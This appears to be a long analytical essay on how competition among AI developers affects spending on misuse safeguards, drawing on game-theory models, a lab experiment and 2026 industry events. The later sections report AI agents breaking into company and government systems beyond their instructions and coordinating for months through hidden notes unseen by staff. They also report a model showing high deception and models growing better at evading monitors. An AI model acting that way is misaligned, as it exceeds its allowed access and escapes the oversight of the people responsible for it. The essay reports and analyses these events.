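Welfare is lowest when only one firm invests. Society spends 5 on safeguards, but attackers use the other firm's model, so outsiders suffer as much as if neither had invested. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists refused by one model could "shop around" for another that will help. They found Grok 4.5 much cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5, so an attacker who could use either would have no reason to keep trying to jailbreak Claude.

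In practice some attackers won't switch. Suppose half of the harm comes through each model, and a share s of the attackers blocked by one model move to the other. Protecting one model then prevents harm of 15 × (1 − s), and total welfare is 180 − 15s. This is higher than the 170 without protection only if fewer than two-thirds of the blocked attackers switch. The second firm's safeguards become more valuable as more attackers switch, adding 10 to total welfare if none do and 25 if all do. With six firms and free switching, five could pay for safeguards without preventing any harm until the sixth did the same.

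Attackers probably switch models more readily than honest customers do. A business has contracts and software built around one model, while an attacker may need only a new account. Someone acting on impulse might still give up after a refusal, and switching helps only if the other model is good enough for the job. A developer whose model is far ahead can prevent harm on its own, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Its safeguards prevent much less harm once a poorly protected rival or an open-weight model catches up.

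*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of dilemmas for testing AI models, includes an invented case much like this one. The safety leads of two companies, OrionAI and NovaMind, are negotiating an informal standard against abuse. Each company does best if it quietly loosens its safeguards while the other stays strict, because it then gains the profitable borderline users, and does worst if it alone stays strict. These payoffs make g negative.

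However, the case is inconsistent about whether malicious users switch companies. The strict company expects them to move to its rival, so that global risk stays high. Yet a company that loosens its safeguards expects to benefit because its strict rival still blocks many malicious users. If those users move to the looser company, most of that benefit disappears.

### When business customers compete

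*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines one source of a positive g, competition among businesses that buy access to an AI model from the same provider and build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If that happens, the agency suffers a damaged reputation or a penalty, and the provider does not.

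The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. Each agency can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. Its cost of serving a customer is

cost = a + b / (safety training data)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β is how quickly more data prevents them.

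An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. The agency gains from this, but the agencies as a group do not, so they spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, just as the two firms do when g is 8. Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of the excess. If β = 1 and the products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), two agencies would choose a level of safety about 29% above the one that maximises industry profit, and five agencies would choose a level about 91% above it.

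Tsoy finds that stronger competition can also reduce total safety investment. When more agencies divide a market, each sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent, so each has less reason to spend on safety.

The provider may spend too little on safety because a safer AI model helps every agency, but the provider receives only the part of that benefit it can win in bargaining. It invests more when it has more customers or a stronger bargaining position, and when it charges a flat subscription rather than a price per token. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in Tsoy's model, but a very strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

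These results explain spending on a bank's or a travel agency's chatbot better than spending on weapons classifiers. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors, which harm the business that uses the model. If a terrorist gets help with a nerve agent from the same model, the travel agency loses nothing and has no reason to pay for prevention. Tsoy's main analysis also has only one provider, so it can't show how competition among Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft affects what each spends.

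### When safety costs time

Much of the theory on AI competition is about developers racing to finish first, with safety slowing them down. In an early paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

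A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, the equilibrium follows from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

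s = µ / (e × n),

with s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, they take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can increase the risk of disaster. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know either their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut safety.

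Only the winner's safety matters in this model, because the other teams never release anything. Misuse is different because several companies sell capable AI models at once, and attackers can choose the one with the weakest safeguards, even if its developer came third in the race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why developers would race as fast as they do. In Gan's analysis, three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into research on more capable models. The sooner a lab builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize. But speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs. The catastrophe Gan considers is a loss of human control over AI, not misuse.

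In the main example, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the final stage. A shared rule that maximised their joint value would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

Gan breaks the difference down by calculating how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. Of that gap, 0.5 points come from the externality, since a lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest, since a lab that waits improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize.

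How much of the 69-point gap in catastrophe risk each cause explains is harder to determine, because it depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done after removing the externality. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every reason to hurry three times as much weight relative to that danger. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, and this average falls to 44% when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

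The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race at that speed. The comparison between causes is therefore more informative than the dates.

Gan also finds that if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule while its rivals respond as they like, risk across the industry falls by only 27% as much as it would under the rule. This resembles the problem of partial adoption of safeguards, except that the benefit is lost because rivals keep racing rather than because attackers switch developers.

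Gan also tests what happens if every lab has to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would have fallen further without the extra capability research. Misuse safeguards could have a similar side effect, since Anthropic's classifiers made it willing to sell a stronger model to the general public.

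In Gan's model, open publication slows the race to the pace of the common rule, because no lab can get ahead when all labs share every finding at once. The model contains no attackers, so this result does not support open-weight releases as a defence against misuse.

### When an attack would hurt the firms too

The two-firm game so far is not a prisoner's dilemma, although Amodei used that term for the temptation to drop classifiers. With g = −4, each firm earns 100 when neither uses safeguards and 95 when both do, so both firms prefer to leave outsiders unprotected. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if an attack also hurts the firms, for example through public anger or new restrictions on the whole industry.

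Suppose each firm suffers a loss whenever an attack happens, whichever model the attacker used. The table shows what one firm earns when g is −4.

| Loss to each firm from an attack | Both invest | Neither invests | It invests alone | Only its rival invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 100 | 91 | 104 |
| 7 | 95 | 93 | 84 | 97 |
| 12 | 95 | 88 | 79 | 92 |

A loss of 7 produces Amodei's dilemma. Both firms would rather have safeguards everywhere (95) than nowhere (93), but each earns 97 by dropping its own while its rival keeps paying. A single company that owned both models would invest, so competition lowers protection here. At a loss of 12, a firm prefers to invest as long as its rival does. If the rival doesn't, the firm won't either, because its own safeguards can't stop an attacker who switches to the rival's model. It is therefore stable for both firms to invest or for neither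 to, and they need some way to trust each other to reach the better outcome.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a much richer model of development speed. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant fraction v of full speed. There is no danger while the leading AI model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

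The simplest version has a constant risk λ beyond the safe point. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. For each unit of current profit, the future is then worth

The value is 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race, and 1 / (r − v(α − β)) if both keep pace with safety.

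Pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − v)(α − β). With r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4. If λ is 0.3, racing is worth about 0.43 and the firms race. If λ is 0.9, racing is worth 0.34 and both firms would prefer to pace. They may still race, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead. For a leader to gain by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, λ must exceed (1 − v)α, which is 1 in this example.

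In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough danger therefore rules out a permanent race, whereas no shared loss in the table forces a firm to buy safeguards. The results differ because risk in their model depends on the most advanced AI system, which the leading firm controls, so that firm can reduce the danger by itself. Misuse risk depends more on the least protected system capable of the harmful task, and a careful firm can't control its rival's system.

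Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk needed to sustain pacing falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. Gan found that labs sped up in response to more safety research, but unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, those labs had no way to reward or punish each other over time.

Restraint is harder when a firm can see its rival's progress only after the rival puts an AI model on sale. In the example with λ = 0.9, secretly speeding up is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, and its value approaches 0.42 as the delay before the rival notices grows. Speeding up becomes more attractive than pacing once that delay exceeds about 0.6 time units in the economic model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in AI companies to reveal progress before a release.

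Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't react afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close only adds to the pressure to cut safety. Companies that sell AI models can respond to each other, since they can strengthen or weaken a classifier in any week. They could more easily trust each other's safeguards if outsiders regularly tested those safeguards and published the results.

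The model's assumption of a shared disaster is its weak point when applied to misuse. A chemical attack planned with one company's chatbot probably wouldn't end every AI developer's profits. Governments may also punish one company alone, as the US government did in June. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account. Misuse makes pacing harder to support, since firms may bear only a small part of the loss.

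### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Each participant played a company racing against one competitor, and in every round both simultaneously chose between Safe and Unsafe development.

A Safe choice moved the player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Each round, an Unsafe choice also earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe choice earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

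At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had gained from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The prize made small advantages very valuable. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback would be only 10%, and the player could expect about 99 units. But if both players in that group always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 7 units each.

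From the second round on, players chose Unsafe in about 58% of decisions. The rate was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The clearest other pattern in the study was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

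The evidence for this second pattern is fairly weak. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included players' first choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it excluded them. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again with new participants.

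The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. The groups differed only in the size of the risk. A test of competition would need a group without a competitor, or with a smaller prize for winning.

The results may not apply directly to companies for other reasons too. Participants could earn at most £5 in bonuses in a session of about 20 minutes, and they answered to no colleagues, customers or regulators. They could see every choice their rival made, whereas a company may not know how well its competitors' safeguards work. Participants also bore the danger of the risks they took. A developer that neglects safeguards imposes most of the danger on other people, so it may have even less reason to hold back than the participants did.

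Replacing the human players with AI doesn't solve these problems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the race with leading language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people had.

Copying seems more likely to carry over to AI companies than the effect of falling behind, because it had stronger support in the data and doesn't depend on small stakes. A company that sees a competitor gain from weaker safeguards has an obvious reason to weaken its own. The experiment at most makes this plausible, and confirming it would require evidence of what companies have actually done.

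### Delay and running costs

Race models fit the period before a release better than the period after it, because a developer falls behind when it spends months building and testing safeguards. With Gan's numbers, if one of three equal labs is delayed by a month, its worse odds of winning reduce the value it expects by about 2.5%. That is ten times what it loses by receiving its profits a month later.

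Once a model is on sale, a classifier is mostly a running cost, which the developer pays whether or not anyone is racing. Price competition therefore matters more than the race to be first. A company well ahead in capability has little reason to rush, but it may still want to cut costs if its rivals charge less.

Cuts to running costs are also easier to reverse than cuts to testing before release. A company that weakened its classifier can restore it within days if customers complain or a rival responds, but it can't take back the harm already done by a model it released without proper testing. Open-weight models are the exception, since nobody can recall them.

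Cheaper safeguards should encourage investment in any market where g, the gain in sales, is slightly positive. In the two-firm game, investing is worthwhile for a firm only if g exceeds the cost of its safeguards. If that cost fell from 5 to 0.8, roughly in line with the fall in the computing that Anthropic's classifiers need, a gain in sales of 1 would justify the investment.

But if g is −4, a firm that added safeguards alone would lose 4 in sales, so they wouldn't be worth adding even if they were free. Reducing false refusals would then increase safety investment more than reducing computing costs would, because it raises g.

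## Has competition so far increased or reduced protective work?

AI developers have built more safeguards against misuse since 2024, but several have also weakened their promises to stop work if a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise. Competition explains the new safeguards less well. Most of them appeared when a developer's tests showed that a model had become more dangerous, when something had gone wrong, or when a government intervened.

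### What is known about spending

Outsiders can't add up what the industry spends on misuse safeguards, because most of the figures companies have given also cover other work. Microsoft wrote in a transparency report in May 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time, but their work included fairness and privacy. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security, and had spent more than $20 billion on it since 2016. Much of that money went on policing posts on Facebook and Instagram, so the figure is a poor guide to what Meta spends on safeguards for its AI models.

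Anthropic has been more specific, but only about parts of the work. Amodei said classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The company also doubled its staff working on cyber safeguards before it launched Fable 5, but did not disclose the number.

Figures for total AI spending are easier to find. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Anthropic alone has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. If it uses half of that to run models, and classifiers take 5% of that half, the classifiers would use $20 billion of computing. Anthropic's newest classifier design, which adds about 0.8% to running costs, would use about $3 billion.

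The drop from $20 billion to $3 billion would not mean weaker protection, since testers found fewer serious weaknesses in the new design than in the old one. Spending is therefore a poor measure of protective work, even when a company discloses it, and staff numbers are becoming one too. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A small team that hands most of its experiments to Claude may get more done than a large team did two years ago.

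The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety but does not give their budgets. In July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded the previous winter, four did worse, three stayed the same, and only Meta improved. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the nine.

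The reviewers based these grades on much more than misuse safeguards, including military contracts, company governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C therefore doesn't prove that its models became easier to misuse, and in tests that summer FAR.AI found GPT-5.6 Sol very hard to jailbreak. Developers' actions and their timing are better evidence than the money or the grades.

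### Classifiers spread from one developer to the next

Within about a year, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Meta all described new classifiers, filters or monitors for their most capable models.

| Date | Developer and model | New protection | What the developer had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It could not rule out serious help to people with basic technical training |
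| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Two-stage monitor for biology | It chose to treat the model as high-risk in biology as a precaution |
| August 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Input filters for biological and chemical weapons | The model had expert-level knowledge of biology |
| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, plus classifiers for cyber misuse | It rated the model "high risk" without safeguards |
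| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Much stricter cyber classifiers | The underlying model was very good at exploiting software flaws |

Each developer tied its new protection to what its own model could do, though this could look like companies matching each other's safeguards to keep their customers. Competition still helped make the safeguards necessary, because rivalry in capability pushed several companies' models towards the same danger level at about the same time.

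The order in which companies added safeguards also suggests that customer demand alone doesn't explain them. Companies started with biology, where safeguards offered little benefit to ordinary customers and could make the models less useful to biologists. A company trying to please business buyers would more likely have started with stolen passwords or leaked data. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI attributes the early focus on biology to the companies' voluntary commitments.

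Governments had helped to bring about those commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces how they spread. The first developer published a safety framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Reputation probably mattered too, since companies may have signed to look as responsible as their rivals, but that motive is hard to separate from the governments' invitation.

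Gaps between developers' safeguards did not close quickly, which suggests that one developer's safeguards are not enough to make its rivals follow. In FAR.AI's 2026 tests, OpenAI's input checks covered cyberattacks as well as biology, while Google's blocked almost nothing outside biology. Google may have needed more time to refine new checks. Lack of money is a less likely reason, since the company is so rich.

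### Shorter tests in 2025, longer ones in 2026

The most direct report of competition reducing protective work concerns OpenAI's testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months previously. Testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, lasted six months, and one person who took part said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

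The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true. Microsoft's PyRIT can try thousands of jailbreaks overnight, so a shorter test isn't always a weaker one. But automation does not help much with dangers nobody has thought to test for, the kind of problem GPT-4's testers described. The sources were anonymous, but they knew the company and named competition as the cause, so their account is better evidence than timing alone.

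OpenAI took longer in another case. In July 2025, it postponed its open-weight model a week before the planned launch to review high-risk areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, the research lead, said the company could not withdraw the model once it was out. OpenAI released it in August. The difference between the two cases suggests that a developer under pressure takes more care when it cannot undo a mistake.

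Several of the strongest models had longer waits before release in 2026. Anthropic took from April to June to prepare Fable. Hiscott and colleagues explain that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing of another model, Astra, in August after finding that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

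The companies were competing at least as hard in 2026 as in 2025, with both Anthropic and OpenAI preparing to sell shares. Competition alone therefore can't explain why testing became shorter and then longer. Over the same period, models had become much better at cyberattacks and the US government had started to intervene.

### Late and missing safety documents

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with each important model, describing its risks and the tests it went through. In spring and summer 2025, several models launched without one. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

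Google said its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI's reason is fairly persuasive, because it was already selling more capable models. Google's is weaker, because people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro to do harm whether or not Google called it experimental.

When a company publishes its test results late, outsiders can't tell whether it ran the tests before release. It may have run them and put off writing them up because it was in a hurry. But a company that can release a model without publishing its results also has less to lose by testing badly.

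Transparency declined more generally that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the average score on a widely used index of how much developers disclose rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The scores overstate the decline, because the index's 2025 edition included some new questions and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Competition is one plausible cause of the secrecy, since details about training data and computing help rivals, but it is a weaker explanation for secrecy about safety tests. A rival gains little from learning how often a model refused questions about nerve agents.

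### Clauses about rivals in the safety frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not add much to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

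OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The argument is sound for one company, but every other developer can make it too. If each developer stays just above its weakest rival, the weakest rival sets the level for the whole industry. The condition that OpenAI stay above its rival limits how far its safeguards can weaken, but they could still weaken a lot.

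Anthropic made such an exception before OpenAI did. Its policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote that some of its measures would lose much of their value unless other developers adopted them, and presented those measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

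Meta and Microsoft let rivals affect their decisions in less obvious ways, as the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 show. Meta set its thresholds by asking how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a Chinese developer released an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, a Meta model with the same ability would no longer be unique. Meta could then give its model a lower rating without changing its policy or announcing anything.

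Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. A model gets the lowest rating for weapons if it doesn't respond to dangerous questions or gives only information that is already public. The higher ratings depend on how much the model helps experts or less skilled people. A rival's open release could arguably expand what counts as public information, but Microsoft's wording supports that argument less than Meta's does, because Microsoft's higher ratings don't require the help to be unique.

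OpenAI and Google used firmer baselines. OpenAI compared a model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, and Google compared it with a world without generative AI. A rival's new model changes neither comparison. OpenAI would still have to rate its own model as dangerous, and could then weaken its safeguards only by openly using its exception. Outsiders could therefore detect a race to the bottom much more easily than if the threshold shifted as rivals released new models.

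When FAR.AI ran its tests in 2026, Grok 4.5 was on sale and cost little to jailbreak, which was close to the situation described in OpenAI's exception. FAR.AI nevertheless found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not let its safeguards fall to the level of its weakest American rival, whatever the exception permits.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training or releasing more dangerous models if it didn't have safeguards to match them, even if no other company stopped. It then replaced that promise with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do together. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

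Anthropic's explanation was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still says in its prospectus that it will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

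This is much stronger evidence than the timing of a model release, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the cause. That explanation is convenient for the company, though, and may be incomplete. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic was also getting closer to the point where its old pledge to stop might require a sacrifice. Such a pledge is easy to keep while models are weak, and a company may discover its objections only when it expects to have to act on it.

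The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In December 2025, Meta's framework had still promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if Meta could not reduce the risk. METR listed Microsoft among the companies with conditions for halting both development and release. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting release.

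The institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts" and argued that the changes had weakened safety frameworks in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative.

The retreats by four rivals are consistent with companies copying each other, as the players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. They also fit the simpler explanation that the same pressure affected all four at once. Either way, competition probably contributed. It makes a promise to stop even if others continue especially expensive to keep, because the company loses sales to rivals that made no such promise.

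Yet Anthropic did not cut spending on misuse safeguards after it dropped the pledge. Within four months it had expanded its cyber safeguards team and launched Fable with stricter classifiers than any earlier model had. Anthropic has not yet faced the situation in which the weaker promise matters most, where its safeguards clearly fail to keep up with its next model and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

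### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of safety concerns other than misuse. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain explained that the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond people's requests without checking back.

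These are failures of alignment, meaning that the model did things its developer and users did not want. A better classifier for weapons questions would not have fixed them. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will delay a release for safety, which is one form of safety investment, but not evidence of how much the company values safeguards against criminals.

Scrapping Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI somewhat. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But Jackson adds that OpenAI still planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. By December it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay seems to have lasted two months at most.

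Withholding the model was probably not just a publicity stunt, although calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Jackson expected people to suspect a stunt, but thought that many AI workers sincerely believe in the dangers. There were also signs that investors disliked talk about safety, so such talk would be a strange way to raise a company's value. OpenAI could also have found a less expensive way to look cautious. But it does not seem to have put caution above everything, since it kept selling GPT-6 Astra even though the UK AI Security Institute had just found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

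Several events in the preceding weeks explain the decision better than competition does. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced wider monitoring of its agents, including closer checks on their written reasoning.

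In late September, OpenAI disclosed further incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company again paused training of its most advanced models, a week before it held back GPT-6.1. With AI executives also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, OpenAI had good reason to avoid another embarrassment that week.

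OpenAI's safety framework may also have mattered, even though the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. Under the version that METR compared, models with "high" capabilities need safeguards before release, and those with "critical" capabilities also need them during development. When OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra in August, it paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

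Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was not slowing down. Days before OpenAI described its August measures, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If companies simply copied their competitors, OpenAI would have continued too. OpenAI may have hoped to win over cautious customers, but the users who spoke up were threatening to leave. Most likely, OpenAI took those measures despite competition, after becoming alarmed by its own models.

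One company's restraint is weak evidence that its competitors will hold back too. Jackson worries that Anthropic might exploit a delay at OpenAI, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have even stronger reasons to ignore safety concerns because they are behind.

### Leaders and followers

Jackson's worry matches a prediction from the theory of races, that a losing team has more to gain from cutting corners. The pattern in 2026 fits that prediction fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI, which led in capability, also had the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests and the two highest scores in the AI Safety Index. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were much easier to jailbreak, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the index.

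Differences in how dangerous the models are could produce the same pattern, since a developer with a stronger model has more reason to add safeguards. But in the UK AI Security Institute's contest, capability explained little of the difference in models' resistance to attack, so company priorities seem to matter more. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a greater focus on safety, so the company might invest in safeguards whether it was ahead or behind.

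Meta is an exception. Although it trailed the leaders, it improved its grade, rose from sixth to fourth place in the index, and kept its strongest Muse Wonder models closed. But it also released the weights of Muse Spark Open for free, so the copies people downloaded lacked several of its safeguards. Open weights help a trailing company win developers from rivals that charge for access. Here a commercial strategy probably reduced protection, even as Meta's work on its own products improved.

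Falling behind may therefore make a company less careful, but five or six companies are too few to show that it does. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same developer over several years and checking whether it does less safety testing whenever a rival overtakes it. OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 would count as one such case, since the Financial Times reported them when Meta, Google and xAI were catching up.

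Government pressure is easier to trace because the order or request usually has a date. The US government's request delayed the public release of GPT-5.6, and its suspension of Fable led Anthropic to train another classifier within three weeks. But governments do not always push for more protection. The Pentagon used its supply chain label to punish Anthropic for restricting the department's use of Claude. Nolan reports that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, a month after Anthropic won in a lower court. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Other developers could conclude that some restrictions are not worth the risk of being punished for them.

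### Misuse safeguards and alignment research

Misuse safeguards seem to have grown alongside alignment research, though nobody can say whether alignment received a fair share of the new money. The best-documented case of a company giving alignment work too few resources came before classifiers became widespread. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that the team never received that much computing power and that the company had turned down many of its requests.

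OpenAI introduced its biology monitor more than a year later, so that computing can't have gone to misuse safeguards. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His complaint suggests that OpenAI put product development ahead of alignment research because it was competing for customers.

The two kinds of work also help each other. The Anthropic classifier that takes the least compute reads a model's internal activations, a technique that came partly from research into how models work internally. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect a user's plan for a cyberattack or an agent's own plan to break out of a test. OpenAI strengthened this monitoring because of its agents' behaviour, but the change may also make it harder for criminals who use those agents to hide.

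Shared tools can also fail for all the developers who use them at once. According to Mills, newer models reveal less about how they reach their answers, so their reasoning is less useful to either kind of monitor. Anthropic has warned investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. The AI Safety Index's reviewers were sceptical of monitoring in general, because detecting a danger does not prevent it.

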